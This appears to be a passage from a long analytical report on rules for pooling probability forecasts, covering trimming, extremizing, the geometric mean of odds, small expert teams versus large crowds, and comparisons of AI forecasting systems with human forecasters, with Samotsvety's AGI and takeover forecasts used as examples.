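Someone who has already seen the forecasts can nearly always find a reason to drop one. Here are four ways to pool Samotsvety's takeover forecasts. All the figures except the published one are again approximate.

| Forecasts removed | Pooled chance of an AI takeover |
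|---|---|
| Only the highest (91.5%) | 21% |
| The highest and the lowest | 25% |
| None | 27% |
| Only the lowest (3%) | 32% |

Someone who thinks 91.5% is absurd could plausibly justify removing it as a careless answer, and someone who thinks 3% is absurd could do the same with that forecast. The person pooling the forecasts is often also one of the forecasters, as Lifland was, and can favour their own view without noticing. Lifland left little room for this by applying the same rule to all five questions. In March 2022, the group made the trimmed figure its main nuclear estimate because the outliers were so extreme. This was reasonable, but the decision depended on seeing the outliers first.

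Taylor and Taylor recommend the median for states with a low or moderate number of deaths and the simple average for states with a high number. But they grouped the states by deaths at the end of the study, which nobody could have known at the start. A forecaster following this advice would first have to predict each state's group.

With enough resolved forecasts, you can choose the amount of trimming from past results, but the best amount may change over time. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) pooled 90 forecasts of the risk of large losses on the FTSE 100, an index of British shares, and re-estimated the best amount of trimming at each date. Symmetric trimming removed many forecasts in some periods, including the first year of the pandemic, and fewer in others. A team of eight with no resolved forecasts about AGI cannot set the amount this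 way.

Such a team can still decide in advance how many forecasts to drop, how to handle answers of 0% and 100%, and whether people may revise their numbers after explaining them. It can also publish the individual forecasts, as Samotsvety did in January 2023, so readers can apply a different rule if they prefer one.

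## Comparisons of pooling rules on questions that have resolved

A team with no resolved forecasts of its own can still look at how the pooling rules have performed on other people's questions. Most of this evidence comes from forecasting tournaments and Metaculus, where large crowds of volunteers made the forecasts. In several of these comparisons, the researchers tuned a formula on the same questions they used to score it.

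### Geopolitical tournaments

Satopää and colleagues tested their one-parameter extremizing formula on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The formula, which extremizes the geometric mean of odds, had a better Brier score than several widely used rules. The unextremized geometric mean of odds still beat the mean of probabilities and the median, although some more complicated methods did better.

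The best extremizing factor on these data lay between 1.16 and 3.92. The lower factor turns a pooled forecast of 70% into 73%, and the upper one turns it into 97%. Sevilla suggested 2.5 as a default but pointed out that the researchers had chosen the factor after seeing how the questions resolved. A formula with one adjustable number can't overfit a dataset very badly, but another group of forecasters may need a different number. Kokotajlo's review of the Good Judgment Project mentions an expert who thought, after seeing later data, that extremizing's success in the tournament was a fluke.

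Another group of researchers avoided the hindsight problem by testing a correction on questions they hadn't used to fit it. They used forecasts from 1,401 volunteers on 176 questions from a separate project, the Aggregative Contingent Estimation System. They fitted the correction on nine tenths of the questions, scored it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had scored every question. Correcting each person's forecast before averaging improved the Brier score over the plain mean of probabilities by 26.7% when they averaged log-odds and by 19.7% when they averaged probabilities.

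The first of these corrections multiplied each forecaster's log-odds by about 1.16, a factor at the bottom of the range from the 69 events, and then subtracted 0.70. This turned a 50% forecast into 33% and a 60% forecast into 44%. The volunteers tended to overestimate the chance that things would happen, and most of the events didn't happen. Without the subtraction, extremizing away from 50% would have raised the 60% forecast and made that error worse.

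The 44 superforecasters in the partial-information study were much closer in skill to a small expert team. Averaging their log-odds gave a Brier score of 0.128, and averaging their probabilities gave 0.132. Only 23 of the 123 events happened, so forecasting 19% every time would have scored 0.152. Averaging probabilities improved on that base rate by 0.020, and switching to log-odds added another 0.004. Most of the extra gain came from better resolution, and calibration hardly changed. Satopää and colleagues also report that, across the wider project, forecasts by people who rated their own expertise more highly seemed to need less extremizing.

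### Metaculus

Simon M, a commenter on Sevilla's post recommending the geometric mean of odds, tested the recommendation on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters, and about a tenth had 34 or fewer. He applied each rule twice, once weighting all forecasters equally and once giving more weight to those who had forecast more recently.

| Rule | Brier score, recency weights | Log score, recency weights | Brier score, no weights | Log score, no weights |
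|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of probabilities, not rescaled | 0.114 | 0.368 | 0.128 | 0.409 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.430 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of odds beat the median and the mean under both scores, with or without weights. Weighting mattered more than the choice of pooling rule. Adding weights to the geometric mean of odds improved its Brier score by 0.014, while switching from the weighted mean to the weighted geometric mean of odds improved the score by 0.006.

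Recency weights help on Metaculus because old forecasts stay in the pool. Without the weights, a forecast made in January and never updated counts as much as one based on yesterday's news. A small team that meets and forecasts on the same day has no stale forecasts, so it can't get the improvement from recency weights, which is the largest in the table. It would need them only if some members updated later than others.

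Simon M concluded that weighting people by the quality of their past predictions works even better than weighting by recency. His evidence was Metaculus's proprietary forecast, which had a Brier score of 0.110 and a log score of 0.359. But this forecast was available for only 722 of the questions, and its formula wasn't public, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of track records. Simon M also noted that the forecast had been underperforming more recently. On these data, the case for weighting by track record is therefore weaker than the case for weighting by recency.

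The unscaled geometric mean of probabilities is probably at the top of the table because of a bias among Metaculus users. They tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes", partly because people ask about dramatic events that usually don't happen. This rule scored well because it always gives a lower answer than the geometric mean of odds unless everyone agrees. Sevilla checked this explanation by reversing the wording of every question, which left the other averages just as accurate but made this one much worse. He stopped recommending the rule when it no longer came out ahead in a later test.

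The lead of the geometric mean of odds also shrank over time, though the order stayed the same. On 330 of the more recent questions, with recency weights, its Brier score was 0.090, compared with 0.091 for the median and 0.094 for the mean. Simon M didn't publish standard errors for any of these figures.

His script also treated all forecasts as lying between 1% and 99%, so the analysis doesn't test cases where one person says 1% and another says one in a million. The two averages disagree most in such cases.

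### Fitting an extremizing factor to past questions

Sevilla's suggested factor of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score on Metaculus but clearly worsened the log score. You would expect this if the factor made the forecasts overconfident.

| Factor | 90% becomes | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 96.4% | 0.094 | 0.37 |
| 2.5 | 99.6% | 0.099 | 0.55 |

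Extremizing by any factor makes this crowd's forecasts worse. If the crowd had instead been right 96.4% of the time when it said 90%, extremizing by a factor of 1.5 would have corrected those forecasts exactly.

Neyman suggested trying a smaller factor. Sevilla tried a factor of 1.5 on recent Metaculus questions, and it did better than every other method in the comparison. He later ran a larger test on 899 questions, again with recency weights.

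| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Mean of probabilities, extremized by 1.6 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| The same, away from 36% instead of 50% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

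Sevilla chose the factors of 1.6 and 1.55 because they gave roughly the best log scores on these same questions. With both averages extremized this way, the geometric mean of odds leads by only 0.005 on the log score, down from 0.022. So Mennen was largely right about these data. Averaging odds did better mostly because it produced more extreme forecasts and the crowd was underconfident.

Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, which depends only on the number of forecasters and is about 1.7 for crowds of this size, did almost as well as the fitted one. Its success is better evidence for extremizing than the success of a factor chosen in hindsight. But the formula doesn't account for whether a crowd is underconfident, so its success may still depend on Metaculus having been underconfident. Neyman thought that people should choose the factor from data.

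The best result in the table uses hindsight, because the 36% is the share of the 899 questions that resolved "yes", which nobody knew when the forecasts were made. Sevilla found that the running share mostly stayed between 28% and 37% as questions resolved, so a forecaster could have made a reasonable guess at it, but there is no such share for questions about AGI.

Simon M objected to extremizing future Metaculus forecasts. By Metaculus's measure, the community was 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% since, so a factor fitted to the whole history would mostly correct for underconfidence that has since mostly disappeared. He added that some factor will always improve past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated, so finding one is little evidence that extremizing will improve future forecasts.

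A formula from Tammet and colleagues illustrates how the right extremizing factor depends on forecasters' calibration. For two forecasters with independent evidence and a prior of 50%, the factor is 2/k, where k is the ratio of the log-odds they report to the log-odds their evidence justifies. The factor is 4 if they report half the log-odds they should, 2 if they are calibrated, and 1, meaning no extremizing, if they report twice what they should.

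Sevilla replied that a community's confidence probably changes slowly, so the most recent questions should be a fair guide to the next ones. He proposed finding the extremizing factor that would have worked best on the last 100 resolved questions and using it on the next 100. He thought there was about a 70% chance that this would beat the unextremized geometric mean of odds.

Simon M ran a rolling version of this test, choosing the factor each time from the previous 100 questions. Over the last 200 or so questions, the extremized forecast was slightly ahead, but he considered it indistinguishable from both the median and the plain geometric mean of odds. This test matters more than the ones that chose a factor in hindsight, because it used only information that a forecaster would have had. It suggests that a moderate, regularly updated factor did little harm on Metaculus, but that any benefit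 was too small to detect.

Simon M also thought extremizing made less sense when forecasters could see each other's forecasts, as Metaculus users can, because they then have more information in common. That applies even more to a team that discusses its reasoning before forecasting.

### Newer comparisons, and one that the mean won

The mean of probabilities has sometimes performed best. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that it beat the geometric mean of probabilities and every power mean of the odds, a family that includes the geometric mean of odds, regardless of how many forecasts were pooled. The groups were random, so their members hadn't talked to each other or worked together. The forecasters may have been overconfident, which would favor the mean of probabilities because it usually stays closer to 50%.

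Research from 2025 and 2026 doesn't produce a consistent ranking either. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used forecasting-tournament questions with pools of thirty forecasts and found that the median generally beat the mean. Keeping only the twenty or ten forecasts with the best written explanations improved the mean more often than the median, which was already harder to beat. This suggests that selecting better forecasts can have some of the same benefit as using a rule that resists outliers.

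Several recent comparisons pool AI forecasts instead of human ones. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had an AI system forecast 1,610 questions ten times each, and tested a trimmed mean that dropped the highest and lowest of the ten.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A single forecast | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Mean of the middle eight | 0.1142 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |

Pooling improved the score by about 0.004, and the three rules differed by at most a tenth of that. Trimming had almost no effect. Another AI agent that investigated the disagreements among the forecasts did substantially better than the simple mean. This fits the earlier argument that asking people to explain outlying forecasts is more useful than deleting them. However, these forecasts came from repeated runs of one AI system, which differ partly by chance and may be a poor guide to disagreements between people.

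*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) ran five forecasts per question and preferred averaging log-odds, though it acknowledged that this preference was empirical and had no formal proof. Averaging log-odds made failed runs less damaging. If four runs return 95% and the fifth fails and returns 50%, the mean probability is 86%, while averaging log-odds gives 91%.

The same thing can happen in a small team if a member says 50% because they know nothing about the question. The damage is greater for rare events. If four people say 2% and the fifth says 50%, the mean is 11.6% and the geometric mean of odds is 4.3%. Letting people abstain would be better still.

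The geometric mean of odds also scored slightly better in *ForecastBench*'s comparison of three language models, described earlier, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Together, the newer results give no strong reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds to the median, and the trimmed version has no clear advantage over either.

### Tests on small groups

Few of these comparisons involve teams of five to fifteen people. An older study with even smaller groups, Seaver's *Assessing probability with multiple individuals* (1978), compared several forms of group discussion with several mathematical formulas, and judged the resulting probabilities by scoring rules, calibration and extremeness. In one experiment, 11 groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions. The mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds performed about equally well.

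Sevilla attributes Seaver's result to the individual answers all lying between 5% and 95%, where the two averages are usually close. For example, if four people say 10%, 30%, 40% and 90%, the mean is 42.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 42.2%. But the averages can still differ noticeably within that range, as when three people say 95% and one says 5%, which gives 72.5% and 81%. Seaver's result would make sense if such lopsided disagreements were uncommon, and we can't use it to judge which rule is better for a risk that everyone puts below 5%.

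*Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied groups that worked more like today's small expert teams. In two of its three datasets, people researched a question and gave an anonymous probability with their reasons. They then saw everyone else's answers, discussed the differences and gave a second anonymous probability. One set of questions asked whether published findings in social and behavioural science would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies.

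Hanea and colleagues pooled the second answers with many formulas. Most were weighted means of the probabilities, with more weight on people who showed signs of good judgement, such as better reasoning or more willingness to change their minds. Most of the formulas beat both the simple average and the median, which suggests that weighting can still help after a discussion. Nearly all the formulas had similar accuracy.

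They used these signs of good judgement because they had too few resolved questions to measure each person's accuracy directly. Measuring how well someone estimates probabilities takes many more questions than measuring how well they estimate quantities, because a yes-or-no outcome is weak evidence of whether 20% or 30% was the better forecast. A small team that wants to weight its members by track record has the same problem.

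### What a useful test would need

A test of pooling rules for small teams would also need a lot of questions. Suppose one rule gives the correct probability p and another is off by d. The correct rule's expected advantage on the Brier score is d² per question, but chance makes the difference between the two scores vary with a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)). The expected advantage reaches two standard errors after

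16p(1 − p) / d²

independent questions. The table assumes that the correct probability is always 15%.

| Difference between the rules | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 20,400 |
| 3 points | about 2,270 |
| 5 points | 816 |
| 10 points | 204 |

Even with this many questions, the test would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a gap of two standard errors. The same formula suggests that the superforecaster study, which had 123 questions, would have needed roughly 500 to 600 to establish its gap of 0.004 between the two averages.

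For Samotsvety's forecasts of AGI by 2030, the mean and the geometric mean of odds differ by half a percentage point, and it would take more than 100,000 resolved questions to tell which is more accurate. The choice matters little when they are that close, so a practical test should concentrate on questions where they differ more. When the mean is 5% and the geometric mean of odds is 1%, about 100 questions would be enough if the geometric mean is correct, and about 475 if the mean is correct. No feasible number of questions would be enough for risks of one in a million.

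Drawing many groups of eight from the Metaculus crowd would be an easy way to see how each rule behaves with eight forecasts. But the members of these artificial teams wouldn't have discussed anything, and even a thousand teams answering the same question would share one outcome, so the number of questions would still limit the test.

A better test would use several real teams and record everyone's forecasts before and after discussion. Ungar, Mellers and colleagues (2012) provide a partial model in *The Good Judgment Project*, where they randomly assigned more than 2,000 forecasters to work alone, see other people's predictions, trade in a prediction market or work in teams. Random assignment would let researchers check whether discussion changes which pooling rule works best and how much extremizing a group needs. Researchers would have to choose the rules before seeing any results and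 fit extremizing factors only to earlier questions.

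## Small selected groups against larger crowds

The choice of pooling rule usually changes a team's accuracy only slightly, so the team's members and size may matter more. A team of eight can't cancel out as much random error as a crowd of a thousand, but its members can be better forecasters. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how similar the forecasters' errors are.

### How much a larger group helps

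Call the gap between a forecaster's log-odds and the correct log-odds their error. Suppose that errors average zero, that each forecaster's error has variance s², and that the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², so

variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

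The part that depends on n shrinks as the group grows, but the rest stays at rs². The table shows the result when s² is 1.

| Forecasters | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.5, averaging the first eight people reduces the variance from 1 to 0.56, and adding the next 992 only reduces it to 0.50. Eight slightly better forecasters can therefore beat the thousand. If each has an error variance of 0.8, their average has a variance of 0.45, and they would still match the crowd at 0.89 each. If the correlation is only 0.2, the crowd is much harder to beat, and the eight would each need an error variance of 0.67 or less to match it.

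Discussion can cancel the small group's advantage. If it raises the correlation among the eight members from 0.5 to 0.7 and does nothing else, the variance of their average rises from 0.45 to 0.59, which is worse than the crowd. Discussion may also make each member more accurate, but it would have to reduce each member's error variance from 0.8 to about 0.61 to bring the variance of the average back to 0.45.

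Averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. If all the forecasters' log-odds are too high by b, their average is also too high by b, which adds b² to its expected squared error however large the group is. For example, if every member of Samotsvety overestimates the log-odds of an AI takeover by 0.5, their pooled forecast of 25% should be 17%, and recruiting more people with the same bias wouldn't correct it. The members couldn't detect the bias by comparing their forecasts, because it shifts all of them by the same amount.

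### Picking the best few

Mannes, Soll and Larrick, in *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), tested small groups using simulations and 90 existing data sets. They found that averaging the judgements of five knowledgeable people was very accurate in a wide range of settings. This method weights the chosen people equally and ignores everyone else. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, describe it as a compromise between pooling more information and leaving out less accurate judgements.

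One forecaster who looked at the results described the select crowds as better "although not by much", and noted that the study measured mean absolute error. That measure is reasonable for quantities such as the unemployment rate, but it isn't a proper score for probabilities. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely has an expected absolute error of 0.42 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%. Choosing team members by absolute error on yes-or-no questions could therefore select the most overconfident people.

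Choosing people by individual accuracy also ignores how similar their errors are. The average of the eight forecasters above with an error variance of 0.59 improves only to 0.587 when a ninth person just like them is added. Adding a much less accurate person, with an error variance of 1.2 but a correlation of only 0.3 with the others' errors, lowers it to 0.54 because that person makes different mistakes.

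Budescu and Chen (2015), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, try to measure how much each person contributes to the crowd's accuracy. They compare the crowd's score with and without each person, average the difference over many questions, and give weight only to people whose presence improved the score. Someone whose forecast always equals the crowd's average contributes nothing, however accurate the average is, because removing them doesn't change it. In their first study, 1,233 people forecast almost 200 current events. Weighting by contribution beat both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy. The method also worked on economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank, and Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied it to a multi-year geopolitical tournament.

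The method needs a track record for each forecaster. Chen's *Contribution weighted model* reports simulations in which 15 contributors and 40 practice questions were enough, at a saving of 46%. It adds that the method works best when the crowd has some expertise from training or teamwork. A small team could collect 40 resolved questions on politics or economics within a year, but the weights would then reflect who improves the forecasts on those topics.

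### The Good Judgment Project's elite crowds

The most direct comparison of small elite crowds with larger ones comes from the last season of the Good Judgment Project. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compares four groups on the same 136 questions. Two of the groups were elite forecasters, who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. One had 139 people in ten teams of 12 to 16, who shared information and then gave individual probabilities. The other had 122 people trading alone in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. The two larger crowds had 430 people in teams and 404 in a market.

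The researchers pooled the teams' forecasts in two ways. The first was a simple average of everyone's latest forecast. The second was an algorithm, tuned only on earlier seasons, that gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate people and then extremized the result. The scores below are Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Method | Larger crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
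| Teams, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Teams, full algorithm | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The elite crowds were about 21% more accurate, a lead of more than four standard errors. Teams had no statistically clear lead over markets. Selecting better people improved accuracy more than using a better formula. Replacing the larger crowd with the elite one improved the simple average's score by 0.062, while applying the full algorithm to the larger crowd improved its score by 0.025. A version of the algorithm that averaged log-odds instead of probabilities scored 0.157 for the elite teams, nearly the same as the 0.156 in the table. The groups ranked the same under the log score.

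The two kinds of crowd were about equally well calibrated, so the elite forecasters' advantage came from resolution, the ability to tell which events would happen and which wouldn't. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could do this as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

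An "elite crowd" of 139 people is much larger than a small expert team, so Atanasov and colleagues also pooled fewer of the ten teams. With only two teams, or 24 to 28 people, the simple mean's average score worsened from 0.166 to 0.176, but every pair they tried still beat the larger crowd's best score of 0.203. They didn't report a score for one team alone. If the extra error is inversely proportional to the number of teams, as the variance formula suggests, one team would score about 0.19, which would still beat the larger crowd, but by less. A team of eight would probably do slightly worse than a team of 12 to 16.

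Some of this advantage may not have come from individual skill, as with the earlier superforecaster results. The elite forecasters had all taken part in earlier seasons and could attend expenses-paid workshops, while 62% of the larger crowds had joined that season. Three years of practice and good colleagues might give a hundred ordinary forecasters some of the same improvement. Most of the elite forecasters were also in teams or markets because of their own choice or their previous group, so the comparison between teams and markets is weaker than the one between elite and ordinary crowds.

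### Why Metaculus's best users didn't beat its crowd

On Metaculus, selecting the top forecasters gave a nearly opposite result. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, ranked users by their reputation before each question opened, then recalculated the community prediction using only the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 forecasters on that question. It covered 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters and 175 with at least 200.

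The best five Metaculus forecasters did worse than everyone else combined. The best 30 beat everyone else on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but not on questions with more. No selected group clearly beat the full crowd, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters the selected groups did worse on average. Even removing the 5 to 30 users with the lowest reputations made the crowd slightly less accurate. Metaculus's own formula, which includes everyone but gives better forecasters more weight, usually did best.

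This needn't contradict the Good Judgment Project's result, because Metaculus scored forecasts over the whole time a question was open, and most users forecast when they felt like it. A group of five can easily go months without an update, while a crowd of 200 keeps receiving new forecasts. The analysis suggests that ten very good forecasters who met on one afternoon might beat a crowd of 200 at that moment and still lose to it over two years. One commenter proposed comparing the groups only at moments when many people had just updated, which would largely remove this problem.

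The reputation score may also have been a poor way to choose people, because it partly measured participation. The selected users had no team, payment or assignment. The result is therefore evidence against picking the top names from a leaderboard and pooling their latest forecasts. It is weaker evidence about people who agree to work on a question together and all forecast on the same day.

### How a track record can mislead

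Teams usually choose members by their scores on resolved questions, which depend a lot on luck. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites a simulation in which a noisier forecaster beats a perfect one 24% of the time over 50 questions. In a contest with hundreds of entrants, many noisy forecasters have a chance to get lucky, so the top scorers are likely to be both good and lucky.

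Top performers tend to fall back towards the average because their luck doesn't last. Atanasov and colleagues measured how strongly people's rankings in one season predicted their rankings in the next.

| System | Correlation, seasons 2 to 3 | Correlation, seasons 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting individually or in teams | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Trading in a prediction market | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Across all seasons, the correlation between performance in one season and the next was 0.38 for forecasters and 0.20 for traders. A forecaster at the 90th percentile in one season should expect to be at around the 65th in the next, and a trader at the 58th. The correlation is probably lower for traders because one large bet can decide a trader's whole season.

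These correlations probably understate how long exceptional skill lasts, because they leave out everyone who became a superforecaster, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. In the third season, superforecasters who had already spent a season in elite teams scored 0.171 on average, compared with 0.196 for people who had just qualified after forecasting alone. That gap could come from the returning superforecasters' extra experience, or from their having already shown their skill more than once.

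The researchers chose the members of the elite crowds from earlier seasons and scored them on new questions, so regression to the mean doesn't undermine the elite crowds' lead in the final season. It does undermine claims that rest on the questions used to select a team's members. Small teams, including Samotsvety, should therefore be judged by the forecasts their members made after joining.

Skill on one subject may not carry over to another either. The Good Judgment Project's questions were mainly about geopolitics. Atanasov and colleagues mention a study in which elite forecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information. But *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* argues that the forecasters won partly because their forecasts were pooled by a better method. In prediction markets, the forecasters did about as well as the analysts, and their plain average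 did notably worse than the analysts. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found no overall difference between superforecasters and subject experts on 38 questions about long-term risks that had resolved by mid-2025. General forecasting skill still seems useful on such topics.

### What discussion does to accuracy

Discussion seems to have helped in the Good Judgment Project, where Tetlock and colleagues estimated that having forecasters interact improved accuracy by about 10%. But the results for elite crowds suggest that it isn't essential. The elite traders worked alone and scored 0.173, against 0.156 for the elite teams. When Atanasov and colleagues extremized the market prices by 1.32, the factor they used for the teams, the market's score improved to 0.161. Most of the teams' small lead may therefore have come from how the researchers processed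 the forecasts. Traders still learn something from each other through the price, so this doesn't compare discussion with complete isolation.

Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment by Navajas and colleagues (2018) that showed a larger benefit. A live audience answered questions alone and then discussed them in groups of five. Averaging the answers of a few groups was more accurate than averaging the whole crowd's individual answers. Stafford finds the result compelling but would like another team to repeat it. The groups had only one minute for each discussion, and the live format made it hard to tell how they used it. The questions also had known answers, so one person may simply have remembered a useful fact, whereas forecasters can't remember the date of AGI because it hasn't happened yet.

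Discussion does the most damage when people copy each other. Suppose that one of the eight forecasters speaks first and each of the other seven moves halfway towards that person's log-odds. The first speaker's original opinion then has 56% of the weight in the average, and each of the others has 6%. For unequal weights w that add up to 1, the variance formula becomes

s²(r + (1 − r)Σw²)

With an individual error variance of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5 before discussion, the variance of the average rises from 0.45 to 0.54 after discussion. The eight-member team is then only about as accurate as three members who haven't talked to each other. Its forecasts would also look reassuringly close together.

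If everyone writes down a forecast before the discussion, as the groups in Hanea and colleagues' study did, the first speaker can't influence those numbers. The written forecasts also show where members disagree and who might know something the others don't. A team that records its forecasts again after the discussion can later check which set scored better. It can also look at why people changed their minds. It is a better sign if the forecasts converged after someone produced a new fact than if they converged because a senior member sounded confident.

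Pooling only the first forecasts would waste whatever people learned from each other. With enough people, it may be better to form separate teams that don't talk to each other. Suppose sixteen forecasters each have an error variance of 0.8, and discussion raises the correlation between teammates' errors to 0.7 but leaves it at 0.5 between people on different teams. The average forecast of a single team of sixteen would have an error variance of 0.58, compared with 0.50 for the pooled average of two teams of eight. The Good Judgment Project's elite teams had a similar structure, because they competed and had little reason to share information with each other.

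### Professional forecasters, crowds and AI systems

Metaculus's Pro Forecasters are the closest current equivalent of the elite teams. Evidence comparing them with the site's crowd is mostly indirect. The community prediction is hard for an individual to beat, and has ranked in the top ten of the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could overtake the community by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. That projection implies that the Pros were about a year of AI progress ahead of the crowd, but it is not a head-to-head test.

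The comparison with AI systems is more direct. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* cover a tournament that ran from January to April 2026, in which ten Pros and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus had chosen the bots, out of 173, for their performance on a separate set of questions. It took the median of each team's probabilities on yes-or-no questions and scored the bots against the Pros with

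100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate. The last column converts the average scores into the typical difference between the two probabilities.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability for what happened, compared with the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
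| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| January to April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1% lower |

The bots showed no clear improvement through the first four tournaments and then nearly caught up with the Pros in the fifth. The Pros still did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

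Nine of the ten Pros also scored higher than every individual bot, even though the two teams' scores were nearly level. The variance formula suggests that combining forecasts may have helped the bots more. The Pros could read each other's forecasts and comments, so each Pro's forecast may already have included much of what the others knew, leaving little for the median to add. The bots came from different developers and couldn't see the Pros' work, so combining their forecasts may have cancelled more errors. Metaculus didn't test this explanation, and with only 99 questions, luck could also have contributed.

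The bots also provide a small test of how large a selected group should be. Metaculus compared the Pros with teams of the top bot, the top two, and so on. The best bot alone scored −4.5, and teams of two to ten scored around −2, with no reliable difference between those sizes. Beyond ten, accuracy fell until it levelled off at about fifty bots, because the weakness of the added bots outweighed any benefit from cancelling errors. This result is much closer to those of the select-crowd studies than to the result for Metaculus's human users, perhaps because none of the bots' forecasts had time to become outdated.

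Earlier evidence of a large expert lead is weaker than it first appears. Lu reported that ten Metaculus experts had a Brier score of 0.0225, on the 0-to-1 scale, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.135. But the experts' figure appears to be a median across questions, while o3's is an average. The experts' average was 0.157, worse than o3's. They also answered only 157 of the model's 334 questions, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. On a separate set of questions, the experts averaged 0.122 over 41 questions and o3 averaged 0.138 over 130. The experts' lead there was smaller than the standard error of their average, 0.031.

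AI systems have quickly caught up with superforecasters on the ForecastBench test. In October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the best language model trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median, FRI reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above that median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

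However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and FRI uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing the systems with people who last took part two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But FRI accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

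Another problem with the market questions is that forecasters could see the current market price, as Dominus (2026) points out in *The copier line*. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, including AI systems and human groups, and none had clearly beaten the price after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. They may therefore have nearly tied on these questions partly because both stayed close to the price, which was already a good forecast.

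AI systems have also done well in open competition with people. Hindustan Times reports that in September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes the Cup's results as closer to "exhibition results" than to a strict head-to-head test, even though its writer works with Preseen, one of the companies that enter the Cup. Entrants choose how many questions to answer and how often to update, and software can update more often than a person with a job.

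All of these contests use questions that resolve within months, and most simply ask whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse when FRI tested them on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts at FRI thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters. Samotsvety's forecasts of an AI takeover and of a catastrophe following AGI were conditional, so a team that added an AI system's forecast to its own on similar questions would be relying on the system where its accuracy is least proven.

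## The record of one small team: Samotsvety

Samotsvety became known for its results on INFER, where its original team of Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland won the platform's first two seasons, both by a wide margin. Samotsvety gives these scores, where lower is better.

| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | INFER's Pro Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
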